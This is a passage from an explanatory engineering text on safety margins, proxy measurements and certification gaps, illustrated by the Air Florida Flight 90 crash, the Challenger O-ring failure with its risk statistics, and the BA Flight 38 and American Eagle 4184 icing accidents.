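Engineers add all this up in what Oates calls a stability assessment. Predictable losses are summed directly. For losses that vary at random from engine to engine, engineers take the square root of the sum of the squares, since all of them are unlikely to be at their worst together. Take the engine with a 25% margin, and suppose that acceleration uses 9%, distortion 6% and wear 3%. Differences between engines account for 3% and the fuel control for 4%:

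9 + 6 + 3 + √(3² + 4²) = 23%

That leaves 2%. Engineers repeat the sum at "pinch points", the combinations of flight and engine conditions where the remainder is smallest.

By convention, a remainder of zero or more means that the compressor will be stable. Engineers often set the random losses at two standard deviations, so if those losses follow a normal distribution, a remainder of exactly zero leaves about a 2.3% chance of instability. In an example from Oates, a compressor had a positive remainder while the aircraft drew off 1.2% of the compressor's air for other uses. With no air drawn off, the operating line rose, the remainder fell to −0.6% and the chance of instability under those conditions was 4.3%.

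A routine acceptance run provides little evidence about any of this. The engine is new, the air enters smoothly and the throttle stays steady for most of the readings, so the run uses very little of the margin. Confidence that the engine won't surge in a hard manoeuvre after years of service has to come from tests of the design and from the estimates in the sum.

### Setting thrust by a proxy

On a test stand, a load cell directly measures thrust, the engine's push. Airliners have no such instrument in flight, so crews set thrust by a proxy. On some engines the proxy is fan speed, the rotation speed of the large blades at the front. On others it is the engine pressure ratio (EPR), the pressure at the turbine exit divided by the pressure at the compressor inlet. EPR is not the same as the pressure ratio on the compressor map.

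EPR has a built-in correction for air pressure. When air pressure is low, both pressures in the ratio fall, and dividing one by the other cancels the change, just as dividing by δ does for thrust. Before take-off, the crew look up the EPR that will give the thrust they need in that day's conditions, then move the throttles until the gauges show it.

The cancellation works only if the probe at the front of the engine really is measuring the pressure of the incoming air.

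### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, a Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm, failed to climb and hit a bridge over the Potomac River less than a mile from the runway. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four on the bridge, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB (2022)). The NTSB published its investigators' findings in *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982).

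The target EPR was 2.04, but the engines were running at about 1.70. Each produced about 10,750 pounds of thrust instead of 14,500, a shortfall of 26%.

The crew had left the engine anti-ice system off, and ice blocked the inlet probes of both engines. Each probe's pressure line also had a small vent hole inside the engine's nose cone, where the pressure was lower than that of the oncoming air. With the front of the probe blocked, the sensor measured this lower pressure instead. Dividing by an inlet pressure that was too low made the ratio too high, so the gauges showed 2.04 when the actual ratio was 1.70. Since 1.70/2.04 is 0.83, the inlet pressure reading must have been about 17% too low.

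At Boeing, investigators reproduced the error by taping over the probe on one engine of a similar aircraft and setting that engine to an indicated 2.04. They then adjusted the other engine, whose probe was unblocked, until its fan speed, core speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow matched the first engine's. The second engine's gauge read 1.70.

The cockpit voice recording provided a second line of evidence. Fan blades make a tone whose frequency is the number of blades times the revolutions per second, so the tone gives the fan speed. The recorded tone averaged 3,175 Hz, so the fans were turning at 80 to 84% of their rated speed. It matched the tone of a test engine running at a true EPR of 1.70 to 1.74.

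The pilots had the same information in front of them. The fan-speed needle would have been about 30 degrees lower on its dial than at a genuine 2.04, and the fuel-flow needle about 42 degrees lower. The first officer, who was flying, said several times during the take-off run that something wasn't right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty", meaning they had reached 80 knots. The NTSB calculated that they could still have stopped on the runway from 120 knots.

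It isn't certain what the first officer had noticed. The NTSB thought it was probably the gauges reaching their target with the throttles in an unusual position. The FAA's account, *Boeing 737-200*, adds slow acceleration and unusually quiet engines as possibilities.

Snow or ice on the wings also contributed to the crash by reducing lift and increasing drag. The NTSB concluded that neither this nor the low thrust alone would probably have brought the aircraft down. When the stall warning sounded after take-off, the false reading led the pilots to believe that the engines were already at their limit, and the investigators think this made them slow to add power. Simulator tests indicated that applying full power as soon as the warning began would probably have saved the flight.

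### Two gauges with the same fault

The aircraft had an EPR gauge for each engine, and the two agreed. This was little evidence that either was correct, because the same snow had blocked both probes. Fan speed was better evidence, since it came from a tachometer that didn't depend on the probes. A second proxy can show that the first has failed only if whatever disables one is unlikely to disable the other.

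A blocked probe could also give a steady reading. While the aircraft waited to take off, the first officer remarked on a difference between the engines, and two minutes later he said the instrument had settled down. The NTSB believes that ice forming on a probe made the reading erratic, and that the reading steadied once the ice had completely blocked the probe.

Other crews had caught the same fault. In a letter sent two weeks after the crash, the NTSB described an abnormal number of rejected take-offs by Boeing 737 and 727 pilots in the recent cold weather. Those crews had switched the anti-ice system on. If a probe is already blocked, the system's hot air raises the pressure in the nose cone, so EPR reads too low and the crew rejects the take-off because they can't reach the target. With the system off, the same blockage lets the gauge look normal while the engine produces too little thrust.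 In a few such cases, crews noticed low readings on the other instruments and rejected the take-off.

The written rule for using anti-ice was also a poor match for the day. The flight manual required it in icing conditions, which included wet snow, and counted snow as wet at about −1 °C or warmer. The air was at about −4 °C. On a literal reading, the snow did not qualify. The NTSB still held that the slippery ground and the snow sticking to the wings should have told the crew to treat it as wet. The revised wording, according to the FAA, requires anti-ice whenever the temperature on the ground is 10 °C or below and there is visible moisture of any form. (The certification rules for icing are a separate matter.)

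The manual now also warns that a blocked probe makes EPR read high when anti-ice is off, and tells crews to check the other thrust instruments. That check works only if crews know what those instruments should show. In 1982 no rule required pilots to work out target values for fan speed, exhaust temperature or fuel flow before take-off, so the crew of Flight 90 had no figures to compare with their four sets of correct readings.

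## The Challenger O-rings: a launch below the tested temperature

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up about 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand solid-fuel booster rocket. No shuttle had previously launched in colder weather. The night before, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had argued for hours about what flights and tests in warmer conditions implied about launching in the forecast cold.

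### Why a cold O-ring seals late

The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, delivered each booster motor in four steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each of the three "field joints" between segments, a lip on the upper segment (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped channel on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, sealed the gap between the tang and the clevis's inner leg. The primary ring was nearer the burning propellant, and the secondary ring was a backup. Putty on the inside of the joint shielded both rings from the heat.

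The rings relied on gas pressure to seal. Designers intended the rising pressure at ignition to push the putty forward and compress the air ahead of it, which would force the primary ring into the gap. They also expected the pressure to tighten the joint by bending its metal parts. In 1977, Thiokol pumped water into a motor case at about one and a half times firing pressure and found that the gap widened instead. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the gap at the primary ring grew by as much as 0.029 inches in the first 0.6 seconds.

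A squeezed O-ring springs back as the metal moves away from it, but it does this slowly when the rubber is cold. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then moved the plates apart at about the speed at which the joint opens. The ring kept contact at 100 °F. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

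Most joints sealed in flight at around 75 °F, even though 2.4 seconds is four times as long as the gap took to open. Springiness alone can't explain this, so gas pressure must have done much of the sealing. But the gas has to get behind a ring to push it into the gap, and a tightly squeezed ring fills its groove and leaves no room for the gas. As the joint opens, a warm ring soon regains its shape and lets the gas in behind it, but a cold one stays flattened, so the gas can flow past it.

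In the cold, a tighter joint could therefore be worse. Earlier use had slightly enlarged the segments at the joint that failed, leaving an average gap of only about 0.004 inches. After the accident, engineers built small rigs that reproduced the opening gap and the ignition pressure:

| Gap before ignition | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 in | Sealed in most tests, at temperatures down to 25 °F |
| 0.010 in | Sealed in four tests at 25 °F, with slight blow-by |
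| 0.004 in | Did not seal at 25 °F; marginal at 40 to 50 °F; sealed consistently without blow-by only from 55 °F |

Blow-by is hot gas leaking past an O-ring before the ring seals. The rigs held the same gap all the way round, but the gap in a real joint varies, so the 55 °F figure may not apply exactly to a full-size booster.

Cold could also affect the joint by stiffening the putty or freezing water inside the joint. Stiff putty could hold back the gas until the gap was fully open. It delayed the pressure by about half a second in one test at 75 °F and by 1.9 seconds in tests at 20 °F. Challenger had stood on the launch pad through about seven inches of rain. When engineers froze water beside a secondary ring on a test rig, the ring failed to seal under conditions in which it had sealed without ice. The Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature,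 dimensions and reuse.

### Which temperature the limit referred to

Three different temperatures appear in accounts of the launch:

| Temperature | At launch |
|---|---|
| Surrounding air | 36 °F (2 °C) |
| Coldest part of the failed joint, calculated | 28 ± 5 °F (about −2 °C) |
| Average through the propellant, calculated | 57 °F (14 °C) |

The air had fallen to 24 °F overnight. At launch, the shaded side of the joint was still colder than the air, while the sunny side of the same booster was about 50 °F.

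People at Thiokol and NASA described the motor as qualified from 40 to 90 °F. On the night before the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, objected that the forecast was below this range. He testified that Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, replied that the 40 °F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant. The documents support Mulloy's reading. In 1980, a review committee asked NASA to fire motors at an average propellant temperature of 40 to 90 °F. The Commission also describes Challenger's 57 °F propellant as 17 degrees above the specified minimum, which puts that minimum at 40 °F.

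On this reading, the launch was within the written limit even though the joint was about 12 degrees below 40 °F, so the common summary that NASA launched below the stated range for the seals is too simple. McDonald thought Mulloy's interpretation "asinine". He argued that such a large mass of propellant insulates itself, and that several hours at 100 degrees below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. Even if Mulloy was right about the wording, the propellant's temperature was a poor proxy for that of an O-ring near the outside of the booster. Mulloy also testified that no launch rule covered joint temperature.

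Thiokol had fired motors on the ground with joints at 40, 45 and 49 °F and found no damage to the O-rings. But those motors lay on their sides and workers had smoothed their putty before firing, while the boosters flew upright with putty that hadn't been smoothed. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F, and Challenger's joint was colder than those in both the ground firings and the earlier flights.

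### The argument on 27 January

Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the forecast that afternoon. By evening they had prepared charts for a telephone conference with staff at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, focused on a January 1985 flight when the O-rings were at 53 °F. Hot gas had passed the primary ring in two field joints, and soot had blackened the grease behind those rings along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Boisjoly feared that colder rings would take longer to seal. If a primary ring then leaked after the joint had opened, the secondary ring might no longer be able to seal it. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 °F.

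Nobody had shown the joint to be safe at 53 °F. The flight at that temperature had produced the worst blow-by so far, and the proposed limit was just the lowest temperature Thiokol had experience with. Lund later told investigators that the engineers didn't know how much further below 53 °F they could go.

NASA's managers had serious objections. In October 1985 two field joints had suffered blow-by at 75 °F, so it could also happen in warm weather. The deepest erosion on a field joint, 0.053 inches, had occurred at 70 °F. In tests, O-rings had sealed even with 0.125 inches cut out of them, more than twice that depth. Mulloy also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30 °F, and 24 flights launched under the existing rules. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice.

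The tests did not establish that a cold ring would seal an opening joint. Engineers had tested the cut rings at ordinary temperatures, so the results could not show whether a cold ring would move quickly enough. The tests at 30 °F left out the joint's movement, so they indicated only that a ring could seal before the joint began to open. NASA's accident team later found that O-rings in a stationary fixture sealed at temperatures down to −10 °F, but failed at 25 °F with an opening joint and a 0.004-inch gap.

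The blow-by at 75 °F was a better objection because it showed that something besides cold could cause leaks, though cold could still have made a difference. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53 °F flight was blacker and covered a longer arc. But he was relying on photographs and his own inspection, and he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson continued to object. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said the managers had to decide and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., Thiokol described its data as inconclusive and recommended launching. According to the Commission, the officials who gave final approval never learned of the original 53 °F recommendation.

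### How the burden of proof was reversed

A contractor normally had to show NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that on this occasion "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said he had changed his recommendation for a similar reason: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

Nobody had flown the joint anywhere near the forecast temperature, so Thiokol could not prove that it would seal or that it would fail. The usual rule required proof that a launch was safe, so the lack of data was a reason to wait. Reversing the rule to require proof that the launch was unsafe turned the same lack of data into a reason to launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints had not failed. Any supposed proof that cold would make all six fail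 would therefore have been wrong about five of them.

Not everyone recalled pressure from NASA. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy thought the discussion resembled those before many earlier flights, and Mason said NASA's comments had little effect on his thinking. Mulloy also complained, reasonably, that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and he said that a 53 °F minimum might delay the shuttle until April.

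Thiokol's engineers had identified a failure mechanism, measured its dependence on temperature in bench tests, and seen hot gas pass the seals on the coldest previous flight. These findings were enough to justify asking for evidence that the launch would be safe, even though no two flights are exactly alike and a programme that stopped for every untested condition would never fly.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After a ring first eroded in flight, in 1981, the programme began to accept limited damage. At a 1984 review, it approved further flights because the predicted erosion was at most 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches, a margin of about 6%.

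In April 1985, a primary ring in the joint between the exhaust nozzle and the motor case eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, but the secondary ring held. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it for each one. Feynman compared the reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return made the next risk seem smaller.

### What the flight record showed

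The Commission counted 10 damaged field joints in 150 exposures (six joints on each of 25 flights, including Challenger). On 27 January, the managers had compared temperatures only for the flights with damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 °F, with no obvious pattern.

When the undamaged flights are included, the record shows that damage was more common on colder launches. Field joints were damaged on 4 of the 21 launches at 61 °F or above and on every launch below 61 °F. The groups for the same flights in the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint are slightly different, with damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66 °F or above and on all four at 63 °F or below. The counts differ because the first includes one damaged flight at 63 °F among the warm launches.

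Only three launches before Challenger had been below 61 °F, so "every launch" is a small sample. The warm group also includes a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The counts leave out the nozzle joints. With those included, 11 of the 20 inspected flights at 61 °F or above had heat damage or blow-by on at least one O-ring. Nozzle joints had a different design, which is a reason to count them separately, but a manager who remembered frequent damage on warm days would have been right.

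### A leak check that did harm

The acceptance test for each assembled joint was a leak check, in which technicians pressurised the space between the two O-rings. This showed whether the rings held pressure in a stationary joint, but not whether they could follow the metal as it moved at ignition. It also pushed the primary ring backwards in its groove, away from the gap it would have to seal.

Putty could hide a leak in the primary ring, so Thiokol and NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch (psi) to 100 and then 200. At the higher pressures, the air was more likely to blow holes through the putty. During launch, a hole could direct a narrow jet of hot gas at one spot on the ring. The Commission reported the share of flights with O-ring damage at each pressure:

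| Test pressure | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
|---|---|---|
| 50 psi | 14% of 7 flights | 12% of 8 flights |
| 100 psi | 0% of 2 flights | 56% of 8 flights |
| 200 psi | 56% of 15 flights | 88% of 8 flights |

The rise from 14% to 56% overstates the evidence from the field joints. No whole number of flights out of 15 makes 56%, and the Commission's own flight-by-flight table lists field-joint damage on six of the 15, or 40%. Temperature also confounds the comparison, because all four flights at 63 °F or below came after the change to 200 psi. Among inspected flights at 66 °F or above, the damage rates were similar, at 1 in 8 for the lower pressures and 2 in 11 for 200 psi.

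Among inspected flights at 66 °F or above, nozzle joints were damaged on one of seven after a 50 psi leak check and on six of seven after a 200 psi check. The U.S. House of Representatives also noted in its report on the accident that blowholes became dramatically more common after the pressure was raised to 200 psi. So the leak check probably did damage joints, even though the field-joint percentages are weak evidence of it.

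A leak check at lower pressure could miss a faulty seal. NASA attributed the nozzle seal failure in April 1985 to a check at 100 psi, in which putty had apparently hidden a ring that could not seal. Raising the pressure made passing the check better evidence that the rings were sound, but it also made blowholes in the putty more likely. Blowholes did help in one way, by letting gas reach the primary ring promptly and push it into place.

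### Estimating the risk at 31 °F

Statisticians later asked what the earlier flights could have shown about a launch with the joints at 31 °F. The Commission's flight table lists that temperature for Challenger, and it falls within the calculated range of 28 ± 5 °F. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used logistic regression to estimate the risk of failure. Lavine (1991) objected to the extrapolation. The earlier flights had covered 53 to 81 °F, so the estimate had to extend 22 degrees below the coldest of them.

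Let p be the probability of damage to a field joint and T its temperature in °F. A logistic model assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − bT

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of damage. The model assumes that each degree of cooling multiplies these odds by the same factor. A fit to the 138 field joints that technicians could inspect after the 23 earlier flights gives a ≈ 5.0 and b ≈ 0.114, so the odds rise by about 12% per degree. At 31 °F,

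ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ 5.0 − 0.114 × 31 ≈ 1.47

which makes p about 81%.

A cruder model assumes that the risk jumps once, somewhere between 63 and 66 °F, and is constant on either side. Technicians found damage in 5 of 24 joints below the jump and 4 of 114 above it:

| Joint temperature | Logistic model | Single jump |
|---|---|---|
| 75 °F | 3% | 4% |
| 53 °F | 26% | 21% |
| 31 °F | 81% | 21% |

The two models nearly agree at 75 °F and differ by only five percentage points at 53 °F, but at 31 °F one gives almost four times the risk of the other. Each curve must closely match the observed damage rates where there were flights, but below 53 °F its shape depends entirely on the modeller's assumption. The flight data can't settle which model is right. The single-jump model fits the data slightly better, partly because the position of the jump was chosen to fit them, but O-rings keep stiffening below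 63 °F, which counts against that model.

The logistic estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval at 31 °F runs from about 15% to 99%. Even that range assumes that the six joints on a flight are independent, although they shared the same weather and two flights accounted for four of the nine damaged joints.

The choice of model may not have mattered much for the decision on 27 January, because even the single-jump model gives about a 75% chance of damage to at least one of the six joints. But damage would not necessarily destroy the shuttle, since all nine joints damaged on earlier flights had held. Estimating the chance of a disaster also meant judging how often a damaged joint would burn through, which had not happened on any earlier flight.

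*Qualification Motor no. 8 (QM-8), volume 1* describes NASA's ground firing of a redesigned motor on 20 January 1989, in air at 28 °F. Engineers had kept the whole motor at 20 to 25 °F for about 31 days so that the propellant's average temperature would be no higher than 40 °F. That month of cooling supports McDonald's point that a single freezing night could chill the joints while leaving the propellant well above its limit.

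## Aircraft icing: conditions the certification tests did not include

Thiokol's engineers knew that cold was dangerous but disagreed about how much the joints could stand. Aircraft designers have also long known about the danger of ice, and regulators require them to show that a new design can cope with it. Ice still brought down two aircraft that had met the icing rules. A Boeing 777 lost power on its approach to Heathrow in 2008 through a process that the icing rules did not address. An ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed in Indiana in 1994 after flying through larger water drops than the rules covered.

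Regulators certify a design once its maker has shown that it meets the rules. The maker may use tests, calculation or comparison with earlier designs, so certification is closer to qualification than to acceptance.

### How British Airways Flight 38 lost power

On 17 January 2008, Flight 38 was approaching Heathrow from Beijing with 152 people on board. At 720 feet its right engine lost most of its thrust, and the left engine did the same seven seconds later. Both engines kept running but produced too little thrust for the aircraft to reach the runway, and it hit the grass 330 m short. One passenger broke a leg and nobody died. *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (Sleight and Carter, 2010) gives the findings of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

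Jet fuel always contains a little water, partly dissolved and partly suspended as droplets. The investigators estimated that the 71 tonnes of fuel loaded at Beijing held up to five litres of water, which is normal. As fuel cools, the droplets freeze at about −1 to −3 °C into tiny ice crystals that drift with it. Between about −5 and −20 °C, which the investigators called the "sticky range", the crystals cling to surfaces, most strongly at about −12 °C. At −35 °C or below, they hardly stick.

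On Flight 38, ice probably began to build up early, when fairly warm fuel from the centre tank ran through pipes that cross the colder main tanks. The engines then drew on the main tanks, where the fuel was at about −21 °C and cooled to −34 °C over the next five hours. The build-up slowed in those tanks but probably continued in the engine pylons, where warmer surroundings could keep the fuel at temperatures at which ice sticks. The aircraft was lightly loaded and climbed gently, so the engines used little fuel, and the slow flow left the ice in place.

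On the approach, the flaps added drag and the automatic throttle commanded more thrust. The faster fuel flow probably tore the soft ice off the pipe walls, perhaps with help from turbulence and the warming of the pylons. The ice then reached the fuel-oil heat exchanger, a block of more than 1,000 narrow tubes that carry fuel through hot engine oil. The exchanger cools the oil and warms the fuel to keep ice from clogging the parts downstream. But the ice arrived faster than the oil could melt it and covered the tube inlets. The engine controls opened the fuel valves fully, but this had no effect.

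According to the AAIB, the exchanger could block when soft ice reached it in high concentration, the fuel was below −10 °C and the flow was above flight idle, the lowest power setting used in the air. Reducing the flow to idle always cleared the blockage, because the oil then had time to melt the ice.

### What the certification tests had covered

The heat exchanger had passed its icing tests, which used nearly 600 parts of water per million parts of fuel when the rules required about 260. The testers cooled the fuel to −42 °C and found only a small rise in resistance to flow, which they attributed to the fuel thickening.

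That margin applied to a steady concentration of water, and hours of build-up followed by a sudden release can produce a far higher one. In later rig tests, investigators twice recovered about 90 ml of water from ice in the pylon pipes. At 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, about 1.5 litres pass through the exchanger each second. If 90 ml of water arrives as ice within two seconds, the concentration is

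90 ml / 3,000 ml = 3%, or 30,000 parts per million

which is more than 100 times the certification figure. Spread over 15 seconds, the same ice would still exceed that figure about fifteenfold.

The rules required testing with fuel cooled to "the most critical condition for icing", which could have meant the sticky range. But FAA's *Boeing 777-236ER*, the US regulator's account of the accident, says people assumed the coldest fuel would have the worst effects. Testing at the extremes makes sense for the many hazards that grow steadily towards them, but the danger from fuel ice peaks in the middle of the temperature range. Flight 38's crew had been warned of extreme cold and were watching the fuel temperature, because very cold fuel turns waxy. The lowest reading was −34 °C, well above the fuel's freezing point of −57 °C, which was good evidence about wax but almost no evidence about ice in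 the pipes.

Temperature was not the only condition the tests missed. AAIB (2009), an interim report, notes that industry guidance already recommended tests at various flow rates and in the "sticky range", the temperatures at which ice tends to stick to surfaces. The guidance did not cover ice that builds up throughout a fuel system and then releases. No one ran an icing test on the complete 777 fuel system, which is very difficult on such a large aircraft. Boeing certified many of the parts by their similarity to those on earlier models.

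Two certification tests had produced odd readings. In the fuel pump test, flow became restricted below about −12 °C, and engineers decided ice had probably formed on a screen fitted to the test rig. In the heat exchanger test, the pressure difference across the exchanger briefly rose. The testers thought ice had probably built up in the rig and come loose, and a repeat test went normally.

In hindsight, the exchanger reading resembles a small version of what happened at Heathrow. The testers' explanation may have been right, but it should have led them to ask whether an aircraft's pipes could do the same. It would be unfair to judge them too harshly, since test rigs do produce false results. The investigators dismissed six pump-screen blockages in their own rig because they attributed them to the way they had added water. They also had an independent reason to dismiss them, since a blocked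 screen would have set off a low-pressure warning and the aircraft had recorded none.

### How well the rig tests reproduced the accident

The ice had melted before anyone could look for it, so the investigators had to show that it could have built up in the fuel pipes. They built a rig using most of the aircraft's right-hand fuel pipes and pumped cold fuel containing water through it at 6,000 pounds an hour. After three hours at −12 or −20 °C, ice 1 to 2 mm thick lined the pipes, but very little formed at −34 °C.

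They then raised the flow to shake the ice loose. After three hours of build-up, a flow of 10,000 pounds an hour had no effect. After six hours, with no hot oil in the exchanger, the flow fell to 11,000 pounds an hour in one test and 6,000 in another, although the pump could normally deliver about 30,000. With hot oil running, as in a real engine, the lowest flow in any test was 17,000. On Flight 38 it had fallen to between 5,000 and 6,000.

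The tests demonstrated each step, but none matched the accident from beginning to end. Identical runs produced very different amounts of ice, and the investigators didn't know whether ice made in the rig had the same properties as ice formed in flight. Flight data provided separate evidence of a blocked heat exchanger in the right engine. Its oil pressure fell as the engine accelerated, which suggests that the blockage was making the oil hotter. The recording from the left engine stopped too soon to show this, and the AAIB calls a blocked exchanger there only the most likely explanation.

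### One flight in 175,000

Analysts also compared Flight 38 with the records of 175,000 other 777 flights. Its fuel temperatures were unusual but within the aircraft's operating envelope, and other flights had matched them. Only Flight 38 combined low fuel flow in the cruise with high flow on the approach while the fuel was cold.

Some caution is needed here, because the analysts had selected about 350 recorded quantities, and almost any flight will be unique in some combination of them. The result carries weight mainly because the rig tests had tied these three quantities to a physical process. It also shows that the fleet's good record provided little evidence about this hazard, because only one of those flights had experienced the combination, and it lost thrust in both engines.

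A second event soon showed that the danger extended beyond the combination. On 26 November 2008, the right engine of a Delta Air Lines 777 lost power for 23 minutes while the aircraft was cruising at 39,000 feet between Shanghai and Atlanta, far from its approach. Its engines were the same type as those on the Heathrow aircraft, and its fuel was also at −22 °C. About an hour before the power loss, a climb had raised the fuel flow from 6,900 to 10,900 pounds an hour.

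Delta's crew followed a procedure that regulators had made compulsory after the Heathrow accident, which was to hold the throttle at idle for 30 seconds and then apply full thrust. Once they reduced power and descended, the ice melted and the engine recovered. The same steps would have done little to help Flight 38, whose crew noticed a thrust problem only 48 seconds before touchdown. Another interim measure was meant to clear the ice earlier, by requiring crews with fuel below −10 °C to apply maximum climb thrust for at least 10 seconds within three hours of starting their descent. Regulators later cut that limit to two hours.

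The exchanger's tubes had stuck out about 4 mm from its face, and ice had collected around them. As a lasting remedy, Rolls-Royce made the tubes flush with the face. In tests, the new version withstood soft ice at fuel temperatures down to at least −44 °C. Regulators ordered airlines to fit it, and the FAA reports no further events in the 777s with Rolls-Royce engines. The same kind of blockage had also caused two losses of thrust in Airbus A330s with a related engine.

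### American Eagle Flight 4184 and the size of a drop

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. It was flying through freezing drizzle, drops that stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze on contact. As it descended through about 9,100 feet, it rolled sharply to the right. The crew could not recover, and all 68 people on board died.

The front edge of the ATR's wing had rubber "boots", which inflate every minute or every few minutes to crack off ice. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, designers typically decide how far back such protection must reach by calculating where drops 40 microns (0.04 mm) across will strike. Small drops tend to follow the air around the wing, while heavier ones can hit further back. On Flight 4184, some of the water froze behind the boots, so when they inflated they removed the ice in front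 and left a ridge.

The ridge disturbed the air flowing over the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. Low pressure then pulled the right aileron upwards. NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) records that the ailerons moved at more than 50 degrees a second. A pilot could move them at about 30 degrees a second, a runaway trim motor at 37 and the autopilot at 9, so the investigators concluded that the air had moved them. The ATR had no hydraulic power to hold its ailerons against that force.

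In the tests that followed, an ATR 72 flew behind a tanker aircraft that sprayed water. In conditions like those in the certification rules, the de-icing boots worked and the ailerons behaved normally until the stall protection system pushed the nose down. With drops of 104 to 140 microns, a ridge of ice formed behind the boots and the ailerons reversed. When the ice had formed with the flaps partly extended, the ailerons reversed at or before the stall warning.

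### The icing envelope

US certification rules define the icing that an airliner must withstand in a set of graphs known as Appendix C. The graphs have two parts, for long stretches of layer cloud and short passages through cumulus cloud:

| Variable | Layer cloud | Cumulus cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Drop diameter | 15–40 microns | 15–50 microns |
| Liquid water, maximum | about 0.8 g per cubic metre | about 2.9 g per cubic metre |
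| Lowest temperature | −30 °C | −40 °C |
| Standard width of cloud | 17.4 nautical miles | 2.6 nautical miles |

The maximum amounts of water in the graphs apply to the smallest drops at about 0 °C, and they decrease as the drops get larger or the air gets colder. Drop diameter here is an average for the cloud, so some individual drops are larger.

Designers cared about the amount, size and temperature of the drops because they were developing heated wings, and these variables determined how much heat a wing needed and where (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The shape of any remaining ice and its effect on the controls are separate questions.

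The limits in Appendix C came from research flights over the United States in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The NTSB found that the layer-cloud limits roughly match data from the eastern states. The largest average drop size in layer cloud was 78 microns over the Pacific coast, compared with 46 in the east, and Appendix C left the Pacific conditions out. A 1949 paper from the same research programme had proposed a separate class for freezing rain, with drops of 1,000 microns. The figures for that class were calculated from an assumed rainfall because nobody had managed to measure freezing rain.

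According to the FAA, Appendix C covers 99% of icing encounters, so an aircraft that encountered icing 100 times a year would face conditions outside the envelope about once a year. Before Roselawn, people in the industry believed that a design meeting Appendix C had enough margin for all icing, and many crews took "certified for icing" to mean the same. The NTSB rejected this belief, finding that regulators should not certify an aircraft for worse icing than it had encountered in tests unless the manufacturer could show by other means that it would be safe.

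### Widening the envelope

ATR fitted wider boots, and no ice formed behind them in a second set of tanker tests under conditions like those estimated for Roselawn. The FAA also told crews of similar aircraft how to recognise severe icing and ordered them to leave it at once. Pilots have no gauge for drop size, so the instructions relied on visible signs such as ice behind the boots or unusually far back on the propeller hub.

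Changing the certification rules took two decades. The FAA asked an advisory committee for proposals in 1997 and received them in 2005. The final rule, published in November 2014, took effect in January 2015. It added Appendix O, an envelope for freezing drizzle and freezing rain, and set separate conditions for ice crystals, which can affect engines at high altitude. The committee's draft required an aircraft to either operate safely in all large-drop icing, operate safely in a defined part of it, or detect such icing and leave safely.

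The large-drop requirement covers aircraft below 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes), and heavier ones only if air loads can move their controls, as they can on the ATR. The FAA mentions no later change to the envelope in its account, but that account is a history of the accident and its consequences and may not list every amendment.

Even with a wider envelope, someone still has to measure the conditions. During the tanker tests, two accepted methods of processing the same instrument readings gave drop sizes and water contents that differed by up to a factor of two. One method could put a cloud's drop size at the 40-micron limit and the other at 80 microns.

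### A known limit and an unlisted combination

The icing certification requirements already included a limit on drop size when Flight 4184 crashed. The aircraft encountered drops well above that limit, so the gap is fairly easy to describe and repair. Engineers can test larger drops, regulators can raise the limit, and crews can learn the signs that they have exceeded it.

There was no such warning on Flight 38. The fuel, its water content and its temperature were all acceptable, and no instrument measured the ice in the pipes. The danger came from the order of events over many hours, which the rules did not cover.

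The two kinds of gap can overlap. ATR found that the ailerons reversed most severely when ice formed with the flaps partly extended and the aircraft then flew with the flaps retracted. Raising the limit on drop size would not by itself lead anyone to test that sequence.

Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions. The 350 quantities chosen for the study of 777 flights make about 7 million combinations of three, not counting the choice of values or their order. Engineers therefore test the combinations that their understanding of the physics suggests are dangerous. Researchers in the 1950s knew that ice could block fuel filters, but they did not identify the build-up and sudden release of ice that made Flight 38 land short of the runway.

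### Learning from service

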